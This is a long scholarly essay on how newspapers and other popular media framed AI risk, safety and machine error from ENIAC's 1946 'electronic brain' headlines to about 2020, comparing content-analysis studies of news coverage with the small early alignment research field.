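# How popular media framed AI risk, safety and error before large language models

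## The public story and the research on AI safety, 1946 to 2020

Before about 2020, most people who had a view on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) got it from popular media such as newspapers, magazines, paperbacks, documentaries and films. In the same period, a very small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers wrote about how thinking machines could go wrong. Many of the same words, such as "risk", "control" and "safety", appeared in both popular media and this research, often with different meanings. Comparing the two requires a few definitions, starting with "frame".

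### Frames

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a much-cited definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American coverage of foreign affairs, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment and US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a news story include none of them.

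What a writer leaves out matters as much as what the writer includes. Entman takes his evidence from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

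In late June 2015, a robot at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant, north of Frankfurt, grabbed a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate. He died in hospital. *Volkswagen* (2015), a short report from the German broadcaster DW, gave the company's view that human error, not the robot, was the likely cause. It added that prosecutors were considering whether to charge anyone, and whom, and that German rules now required a risk assessment before new equipment was introduced. Business Insider's *A robot killed a factory worker in Germany* reported that the robot was meant to operate inside a safety cage and that the man was in the cage with it.

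Online, however, many people joked about the story after a Financial Times journalist named Sarah O'Connor tweeted a link to it. IBTimes UK's *Terminator?* described the jokes, which were about Sarah Connor, who fights the AI system Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Business Insider found that people were already calling the death the first robot homicide. *Asimov's Laws Violated*, a post on the science fiction news site File 770, quoted another outlet's headline about the "Real Rise of Machines". The post also noted that "has killed" can describe a falling wall as well as a murderer, so a reader can infer intent from the phrase even though the writer has asserted none.

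All of these pieces have the same topic, a death involving an industrial robot. "Robot homicide" is a metaphor, since it describes a machine's movement in terms of a crime. The *Terminator* plot is a narrative, with characters and a sequence of events, and here the readers supplied it themselves. A frame is the argument about problem, cause, blame and remedy, and a writer can make that argument with or without a metaphor or a plot. Sorted by Entman's four functions, three tellings of the Baunatal accident look like this:

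| | Malfunction | Revolt | Employer's negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A robot moved while a man stood within its reach | A machine killed a human being | A worker died at work |
| Cause | A fault, or a slip in setting the robot up | The machine itself | Whoever let a man into the cage while the robot could move |
| Moral judgement | A misfortune, or carelessness at worst | Menace | The firm in charge is to blame |
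| Remedy | Better barriers and procedures | Often none | Prosecution, risk assessments, inspection |

The facts are the same in every column. DW reported details that could support the negligence story but did not tell that story. Anyone telling it would have had to work out which firm was in charge, because the dead man worked for a company from Saxony and Volkswagen had not yet formally taken over the robot line.

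Finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, since, as Entman notes, salience depends partly on what readers already believe. He also warned against content analysis (coding a sample of texts by fixed rules and counting the results) that treats all positive and negative remarks as equally important. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar later argued that scholars had applied "framing" to so many media effects that the word explained almost nothing. Sticking to the four functions gives some protection, because anyone who says that a newspaper framed AI as a revolt then has to point to the cause and the moral judgment in the text. Other scholars use the word more broadly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes frames as interpretive schemas that whole groups share, and narratives as coming and going within longer-running contests between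 frames.

### Where the period begins and ends

The public story began in February 1946, when the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer, and newspapers described it as an "electronic brain".

The end date for this period is a matter of judgement. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, places the great change in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone could try the chatbot in a browser, and AI became an urgent public issue almost overnight. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and again in 2023, before and after this surge in attention. On that evidence, the period could run to late 2022. The case for stopping around 2019 or 2020 is that language models had started to appear in the news by then, so later coverage mixes the old images with the new systems. The usual marker is OpenAI's decision in February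 2019 to hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. The earlier date gives a cleaner sample but leaves out two years in which most of the public had still never used such a model.

Excited talk about AI goes back decades. Rehak recalls that people credited ELIZA, a simple 1966 chat program that imitated a psychotherapist, with empathy and a personality. By 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining about daily reports that computers would soon take over people's jobs.

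### Four meanings of "AI risk"

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and the research on that problem goes by the same name. Newspapers more often wrote of "AI safety" or just "AI risk", and "AI risk" could mean at least four things. (The "AI" half of the phrase was hardly firmer. Rehak's term "Zeitgeist AI" is for the habit of applying the label to anything from statistics to the internet.)

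One meaning is malfunction, where a system fails to do what its designers built it to do, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Arnold and Toner (2021) mostly mean this in *AI Accidents* when they call modern machine learning "profoundly fragile" and worry about its spread into cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons.

A system can also cause harm without malfunctioning, by maximising a goal or score that its designers gave it but that turns out not to be what they wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offers a good test for distinguishing this from malfunction, which is to ask whether the harm would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If it would, checking the system against its specification will not help, because the mistake is in the specification. Engineers still treat the two problems separately. *The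 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for assessing whether the system works as specified.

Misuse by people is the most familiar of the four. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) mentions faked video for political disruption, automated phishing and drones used as mobile bombs. The danger comes from the user, since the software may do just what the user wants.

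The remaining kind of harm comes from ordinary institutional use, when a police force or a bank uses a system for its advertised purpose and people suffer although nobody meant them to. Rehak's example is predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen and in some cases disproportionately flagged Black neighbourhoods. In some cases fewer than one prediction in a hundred was accurate, so this example could also count as malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a related idea, structural risk, in which a technology can do damage by changing the incentives around it. On one disputed reading of 1914, Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the railways worked as planned. For AI, they list monopoly, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as structural risks.

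Real events can be hard to classify. When an Uber test car killed a woman in early 2018, commentators first blamed brittle computer vision, which would make the crash a malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators later found the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. This explanation is institutional, and quite close to the negligence column in the table above. The same difficulty came up in the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, where one commenter placed negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that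 people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

How to classify AI risks is still unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to the summary in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, malfunctions include both unreliable systems and a possible loss of control.

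When judging old newspaper coverage, it matters most what the research field included. Amodei and colleagues endorse work on privacy, security, fairness and economics but concentrate on accidents, which for them include both wrong objectives and failures of learning. So a reporter who exposed a biased scoring system in 2016 was writing about AI risk in a legitimate sense, but not about alignment research. None of the four meanings includes rebellion. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, called the robot rebellion "the stuff of science fiction" and said that the more plausible danger came from indifference.

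### The research in outline

Worry about machines taking over is as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, has the mathematician Alan Turing expecting in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. The main steps after that are these:

- 1960: the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warns that the purpose people put into a fast machine had better be the one they really want.
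- 1965: the statistician I. J. Good argues that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and names the result an "intelligence explosion".
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, publishes a long chapter on AI as a global risk. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.
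- 2014–2015: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute) sets out a technical research agenda, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awards the field's first large round of grants.
- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restates accident risk as a set of problems in ordinary machine learning.
- 2017: researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train systems on human judgements of which behaviour is better, in place of a hand-written score.
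- 2019: a paper on learned optimisation asks whether a trained system could end up with an objective of its own that differs from the one its designers trained it on.

The long gap between Good and 2008 leaves out a few essays, but for most of the period there was no research field for the press to report on, and when one appeared it was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) found that in 2014 nearly all the work took place at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one. These figures cover only organisations working explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence,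 meaning machines that far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task. They leave out mainstream computer science that might have helped.

Headcounts for the whole field are rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* first estimated that about 50 people worked full-time in the field in 2015. A reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high, because the model assumed every organisation had had its present-day staff since its founding. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from 2022, collects other people's figures of about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020. These are all estimates that depend on who counts as a safety researcher, but they agree on a few dozen people. The 2025 analysis puts the 2025 total, including policy and advocacy work, at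 about 1,100.

Researchers in this small field criticized how the public thought about intelligent machines. In 1960 Wiener wrote that one popular belief should be rejected "in its entirety": that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so its makers can always step in and change its course. He wrote that people who believed this had dismissed the dangers. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that too much of the public discussion concerned extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents, which they thought invited speculation without precision. Neither paper includes a count of what newspapers had printed.

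## How much news coverage was about danger

Systematic counts of how often news coverage mentioned AI's dangers came quite late. Fast and Horvitz described their 2017 study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, as the first direct measurement of public concerns about AI, and other teams soon followed. The counts suggest that by the late 2010s about half of all articles on AI mentioned some risk, usually an ordinary one such as technology not working well or jobs disappearing. Fewer than one article in ten mentioned machines slipping out of human control.

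### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz searched every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a fixed list.

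Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds increased after 2009, when coverage of AI began to grow quickly. Mood is a rough measure, since the workers agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. The specific concerns changed more than the overall mood. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined, while fears about jobs rose sharply in the last few years of the period. The share of AI articles that raised "loss of control", which the researchers illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*, grew to more than three times its 1980s level.

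That tripling started from a very low level. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Even if every mention came from a different article, they appeared in only about one in 13,000 New York Times articles. Some of the increase came from AI researchers talking to the press. The paper's examples include a 2009 report on computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future, and a front-page story about its meeting at Asilomar appeared shortly before coverage rose sharply.

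Three workers read each paragraph, and Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of them marked it. They had compared voting rules on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had marked. Of those paragraphs, 81 percent did express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the false alarms but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases, and requiring three lost 82 percent. Because concerns like loss of control were so rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted some false alarms rather than lose that much data.

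The one-vote rule seems reasonable, though the test overstates its accuracy a little. The test included only paragraphs that at least one of the three workers had flagged, so the rule was bound to catch 100 percent of the cases. Fast and Horvitz also did not repeat the test for loss of control, which is a vaguer idea than a military robot. If the same error rate applied, about 187 of the 231 mentions of loss of control would be genuine.

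False alarms could distort the trend in either direction. Suppose that 1 percent of AI articles actually expressed the fear in the 1980s and 6 percent did in 2015, and that false alarms added one percentage point in both periods. The measured share would rise from 2 to 7 percent, so a sixfold increase would look like a 3.5-fold one. But false alarms may have become more common over time, which could exaggerate the increase. An article counted if any one of its paragraphs had the label, so longer articles gave the workers more chances to apply it by mistake. AI articles did get longer, at least in later years. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found in *The news framing of artificial intelligence* that the average length in four news outlets rose from about 1,000 words in 2010 to about 1,400 in 2020.

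Fast and Horvitz tried to confirm the rise by training a classifier on their labelled paragraphs and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which showed a similar upward trend. This gives the finding some support, although the classifier had learned what "loss of control" meant from the same crowd workers. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the exact multiple is less reliable because the 1980s figure must be based on a handful of articles.

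For the decades before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only the newspaper's short abstracts. They found 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. The "robots" were mostly guided missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first abstract about fears over AI and jobs dates from the early 1980s, as does the first reported death, of "a factory worker killed by a robot arm".

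### Business news and business sources

Fast and Horvitz studied individual paragraphs from one newspaper. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had three graduate students code 399 whole articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They report that 52.9 percent of the articles mentioned at least one benefit and 47.6 percent at least one risk. Even this small gap is doubtful, because their breakdown of the same articles into only risks, only benefits, both or neither gives 195 articles with a benefit (49 percent) and 188 with a risk (47 percent).

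Danger was usually not the main subject. Business and the economy was the dominant topic of 143 articles, compared with 34 for threats, 25 for ethics and 15 for science fiction. The risks mentioned most often were technical shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy.

The students also rated, on a three-point scale, how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any of the benefits. Threats to human existence, "runaway train" scenarios and unforeseeable risks scored low.

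Chuan and colleagues sampled five American newspapers, but 1,475 of the 2,211 articles they list by newspaper came from the New York Times. The New York Post, the only tabloid, supplied 14. (They give the total as 2,485, which does not match their list.) They drew the 399 articles in proportion to each newspaper's share, so their findings mostly describe the New York Times, which Fast and Horvitz also studied.

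Chuan and colleagues found that 64.7 percent of the articles cited people from companies and 29.1 percent cited scientists. British coverage was similar. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

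Brennen's team took the argument further in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*. Artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle nearly any intellectual task, did not exist. But the team argued that British outlets, through their choice of sources and comparisons, built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together could solve nearly any problem. A reader who saw AI credited with progress on cancer one day, renewable energy the next and coffee delivery after that might well conclude that one very capable system was behind all of it. The idea comes from a close reading of articles rather than a count, so it doesn't measure how common the pattern was.

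University researchers in the news were not always independent of industry. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16 percent with ties to industry received 64.8 percent of the news mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the academics in each country were never mentioned. Twelve people accounted for 64.1 percent of all the mentions, and two of them were philosophers, not computer scientists.

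The reason companies did so well is less clear. They have large press offices, and one British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some reporters admitted to reworking quotations from other outlets' stories, which would make the same few names appear repeatedly. But Brennen and colleagues point out that causation may also run the other way, since technology companies were hiring prominent academics.

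Coverage that relies on industry sources seems to be more positive. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent emphasised benefits, compared with 12 percent of those where nobody quoted had such a stake. Part of this gap must come from the choice of story, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. Still, about a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties emphasised the costs, and in those the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves.

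### Where the studies disagree

Most researchers agree that the coverage was favourable overall. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found mostly "positive evaluations and economic framing". Garvey and Maskal's 2019 study of American news media also found a positive tone overall. The 30 studies are not independent samples of the world's press. The New York Times alone features in at least five of the studies in this section.

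Studies clearly disagree about the 1980s and 1990s. For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) hand-coded 1,039 articles from the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020. Like Fast and Horvitz, they found that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic over the whole period. But they concluded that it was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and then turned utopian, whereas Fast and Horvitz found that optimism prevailed throughout.

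The search terms may explain some of the difference. Cools and colleagues included articles about automation, and "work" was the most prominent topic in their sample, often in connection with job losses. The Washington Post might also have been gloomier, although they noticed few differences between the two newspapers. Fast and Horvitz are more reliable on this point because they plotted optimism and pessimism year by year. Cools and colleagues give their frame totals by topic and report no figure for how well their coders agreed. They also list "Shortcoming" among the three most prominent frames but later rank it below the utopian "Gate to heaven", which is a contradiction.

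The period each study covers explains more of the disagreement about recent years. In an automated analysis of 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo from January 2010 to May 2021, Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone became more critical over time. The New York Times had the most negative average score of the four. This need not contradict Fast and Horvitz, whose data end in May 2016. Chuan and colleagues saw negative articles increase in 2018, and the share of articles touching on ethics rose from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018. Ouchchy and colleagues, who looked only at coverage of AI ethics, also found that early enthusiasm gave way to critical or balanced reporting. Most likely, newspapers became noticeably more critical in the second half of the 2010s, too late for Fast and Horvitz to record it.

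The results also depend on method. Nguyen and Hekman's program scored tone by how closely an article's words related to a list of positive and negative words, not by asking people whether a paragraph sounded hopeful. For risks, it searched for terms in four categories: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. About 55 percent of the articles contained at least one of these terms. That is higher than the 47.6 percent in Chuan and colleagues' study, even though Nguyen and Hekman left out job losses and technical failures. A keyword search can pick up a passing reference to racism or privacy that a human coder would not treat as a risk of AI.

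The name of the technology made a difference too. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, studied Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcast news from 1991 to 2018. They searched for automation, robots and algorithms as well as AI, and coded 1,176 articles from a random sample. About 44 percent were positive or fairly positive and about 17 percent negative or fairly negative. Risks appeared in 39 percent of the articles overall, but the figure depended heavily on the subject:

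| Main subject | Articles coded | Share mentioning a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 666 | 31.8% |
| Automation in general | 219 | 43.4% |
| AI | 177 | 48.0% |
| Algorithms | 114 | 61.4% |

The figure for AI is almost identical to Chuan and colleagues' 47.6 percent, despite the different country and language. Judging by the figure for algorithms, searching only for "artificial intelligence" will miss some of the most critical reporting. Coverage of other narrow subjects can also differ from the general trend. Brantner and Saurwein mention a study of American newspaper coverage of robotic surgery between 2010 and 2015, in which most articles leaned negative.

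Unlike the American studies, they also checked whether articles assigned responsibility, which roughly corresponds to the cause and the remedy in Entman's terms. Of the articles that mentioned a risk, 68 percent did not state who was to blame or who should act. When somebody did assign responsibility, they assigned it to industry in 45 percent of cases and to politicians in 23 percent. Scientists made these claims almost as often as business people did, so industry was less dominant as a source here. That makes sense, since product announcements do not usually include claims about who is responsible for a harm.

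Reporters could also accept a company's version of who was at fault. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after the bot started producing hateful posts. A study by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, described by Brantner and Saurwein, found that international coverage held Twitter users responsible more than twice as often as it did Microsoft.

### How often machines escaped control

None of these overall figures for risk says much about the fears in the famous headlines. For that, the closest category in each study is more useful:

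| Study | Closest category | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Loss of control of AI | 231 mentions in more than 8,000 paragraphs, under 3% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Threat as the main topic | 34 of 399 articles, 8.5% |
| Brantner and Saurwein | Loss of human autonomy, sovereignty and control | 79 of 1,176 articles, 6.7% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Unforeseen risk or "run-away train" | About 9% of 208 articles |
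| Nguyen and Hekman | None | Not counted |

The categories differ, and most are broader than what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. The Austrian category, for example, would include a driver who feels ordered around by a navigation system. Even so, every figure is below 10 percent. If a typical newspaper had been preoccupied with robot uprisings, at least one of these teams should have found a much higher figure.

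Cools and colleagues describe two frames about losing control. In "Frankenstein's monster", people have already lost control, and in "Kasparov syndrome" (named after the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997), they might lose it. The paper's example of Frankenstein's monster is a machine that takes over jobs, and the frame was especially prominent in articles about work. Counting those articles as stories about machines rebelling would greatly exaggerate the number of such stories.

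No study has a category for a misspecified objective, where a system does what its designers asked and the result is still bad. Coders might have put such a story under "shortcomings", "ethics" or "unforeseeable risk". The counts therefore show that loss of control was a minority subject, but not how often newspapers explained the problem that alignment researchers cared about most.

### Before and after ChatGPT

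Vicsek and colleagues also counted the articles with AI as a main subject in their three newspapers from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019 and fell, before surging in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. The 208 articles they read closely were published during the lull, between July 2021 and June 2022, so they show coverage from late in the period before ChatGPT.

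The coverage was rather sober. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present, and the most common complaint, made in 53 percent of them, was that AI did not work well enough. Disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises, though most articles contained neither. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and just a few mentioned the end of humanity. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and usually when someone was criticising the idea as hype.

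Overall, 46 percent of the articles emphasised benefits and 37 percent emphasised costs. Nearly half of the sample came from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits led by 58 percent to 27. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led by 46 percent to 34. Leaving out this one business newspaper therefore reverses the overall result for American coverage, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between studies.

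It is harder to say how coverage changed after November 2022. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies, by Roe and Perkins and by Ryazanov and colleagues, which suggest that coverage emphasized risks and concerns more than before. A third, by Karanouh, found that positive coverage still dominated. Nielsen describes early research showing that British headlines about generative AI alternated between promises of solving society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

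Comparing these results with the earlier ones is risky. Coverage grew so suddenly that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of articles, whereas Chuan and colleagues and Vicsek and colleagues had coders consider whole articles. Editors write headlines to catch attention, so a sample of headlines could look more dramatic even if the articles had not changed. The volume of coverage certainly increased. A shift towards danger is plausible, but establishing it would require coding full articles from both periods in the same way.

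### What nobody counted

Most of this research covers prestigious English-language newspapers, with the Austrian study the main exception. Brantner and Saurwein also mention work on China by Zeng and colleagues, who found that economic framing predominated in the Communist Party's People's Daily and that critical discussion of social and ethical problems was absent. Popular tabloids, local newspapers and television have been studied much less, and they may have given more space to killer robots. None of these studies covers popular books or documentaries, which could develop a single argument about danger at length.

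Counting mentions also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a paragraph in the business section. Fast and Horvitz's 231 mentions could include a few prominent articles that millions of people remembered and many that hardly anyone noticed. Researchers have nonetheless complained of sensationalism, and they could be right about particular stories even though the average is low.

The largest gap in these counts is the early decades. Apart from Fast and Horvitz's few hundred abstracts, none of them covers the years before 1985. Their search terms would not have found much of the early coverage anyway. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates only from the mid-1950s, so a search for it would miss every story from 1946 about an "electronic brain".

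## Electronic brains and computer errors

Reporters first saw ENIAC at work on 14 February 1946, at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Engineering. The mathematician Arthur Burks told them he was going to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. The machine finished within a second, before anybody had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. People doing that calculation by hand needed three days. The next day, the New York World-Telegram called ENIAC a "magic brain" and the Philadelphia Inquirer called it a "wonder brain".

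Some journalists wrote as if the electronic brain, unlike the human brain, could not make mistakes. That idea made later failures hard to describe. When a robot or a self-driving car killed someone, the ready-made explanations were a murderous machine or a careless human, and most real cases fit neither very well.

### The ENIAC headlines

The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed the nouns, adjectives and verbs that headline writers used for the ENIAC computer in 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring adjectives were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. She reports no categories for the verbs, but they included "thinks", as in the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's "30-Ton Electronic Brain" that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The New York Post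 joked that ENIAC would not mind the baby yet, and the Philadelphia Record told children to tear up their books because the machine was going to end maths.

Infallibility has the least support of the four attributes. Martin lists headlines for speed and intelligence but none for freedom from error. The best example comes from the text of a Los Alamos Times article, which called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" that could do days of human calculation in one stride, without any of the mistakes a person might make.

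She gives no totals either, so the study can't show how common the brain image was. Her printed examples include 11 headlines under "calculator or computer", eight under "brain" and five under "robot". Headlines from the New York Times and the Washington Post are in the "calculator or computer" group. The Baltimore Sun's "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" is surely in the "brain" group by mistake, since it refers to the brain of the inventor, John Mauchly.

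The clippings came from the papers of a later court case, including the personal files of two computer inventors, and Martin assumed that they were representative. She also assumed that headlines could stand in for whole articles, because earlier research had stressed the power of headlines to attract readers and shape opinion. This approach misses a good deal, including corrections that appeared beneath exaggerated headlines. Under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", the New York Journal-American reported a War Department warning that the machine did not replace original, creative thinking. Mauchly said much the same in the Baltimore Sun that day.

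No one measured what readers believed in 1946. Martin's evidence for a lasting effect comes from four surveys between 1963 and 1991, in which a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". The first survey came 17 years after the headlines, and by then people had seen plenty of computers in advertisements and films. One statement respondents could agree with was "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", so the surveys supplied the image they were supposed to detect.

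### Hartree's objection

The best-known protest came from the British mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had tried ENIAC and described it soberly in Nature. On 1 November 1946 The Times of London published an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote to the editor at once, and the newspaper printed his letter the next week under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

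He repeated the objection in a BBC talk that December. Jones (2016) explains his reasoning in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a history of such broadcasts. A computer could choose between two courses depending on an intermediate result, and Hartree was willing to call this "a limited amount of judgement". But a programmer had to work out every possible course in advance, so the machine's independence was an illusion.

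Others besides headline writers used the phrase. In *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), the New Zealand newspaper Press quoted Admiral Mountbatten, who foresaw a "revolution of the mind" and told scientists to stop disclaiming responsibility for the results of their inventions. The British government's press release about its planned computer, the ACE, announced "a New Automatic Brain". Sir Charles Darwin, who introduced the ACE on the BBC, hoped it would match "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did.

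Alan Turing, who designed the ACE, disagreed with Hartree. In a 1951 broadcast he said that most scientists probably considered "mechanical brain" a "mere newspaper stunt", but he defended the description. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes his argument that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer "will behave like a brain".

Martin lists Turing among the scientists who tried to calm the press. Her evidence is a November 1946 newspaper article that quotes him as warning that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves contrasts this phrase with Turing's view that machines deserve "fair play" in competing with people. The remark therefore sounds more like Hartree's, and the reporter may have confused the two men.

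Hartree's correction was fair to the machines of 1946, but it was also reassuring. In another talk in 1951, he said that a computer follows "literally and blindly" the instructions that its programmer has thought out. This is close to the popular belief that a machine's makers always know what it will do. Norbert Wiener attacked that belief in 1960, and a programmer can in fact write every instruction and still fail to foresee the result.

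### "No Wrong Results"

Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) took the brain image further than most newspapers had. In *We Have Never Been Digital*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls it the first book on electronic computers for a broad audience. Berkeley's modest test for a mechanical brain required a machine to handle information, move it automatically from one part to another and control the order of its operations flexibly. Haigh points out in *Conjoined Twins*, in the same magazine, that readers could build a machine at home that passed this test, using some relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper tape readers.

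A chapter titled "Reliability—No Wrong Results" describes a calculator at Bell Telephone Laboratories made of relays, or electrically operated switches. Berkeley put the chance that it would not let a wrong result out at better than 99.999999999 percent. The figure depended on a simple check. The machine stored each decimal digit on seven relays, divided into a group of two and a group of five, and exactly one relay in each group had to be on. If a relay stuck, its group would have either none or two on, and the machine would stop. An error could go undetected only if two faults happened to cancel each other out.

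Berkeley immediately added that the check did not prevent human mistakes, such as giving the machine the wrong instructions, so "no wrong results" meant only no wrong results from a broken relay. To catch some of these mistakes, the laboratory had two operators punch the same instructions onto separate paper tapes, and another machine compared the tapes row by row. This would catch a typing slip by one operator, but not a mistake in the mathematician's plan, because both operators would copy it.

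The book's last chapter is about how society might control thinking machines. Berkeley expected two main harms, physical danger and unemployment. He doubted that robot machines would become dangerous of their own "free will", but thought the danger would be great once "antisocial human beings" had access to the controls. He proposed an international agency to inspect guided missiles, robot pilots and the problems people were solving on giant brains, since these machines could help design weapons. He conceded that such plans depended on people being reasonable, and he devoted several pages to the causes and cure of prejudice. He did not list wrong instructions among the dangers, and he had also excluded them from his reliability figure.

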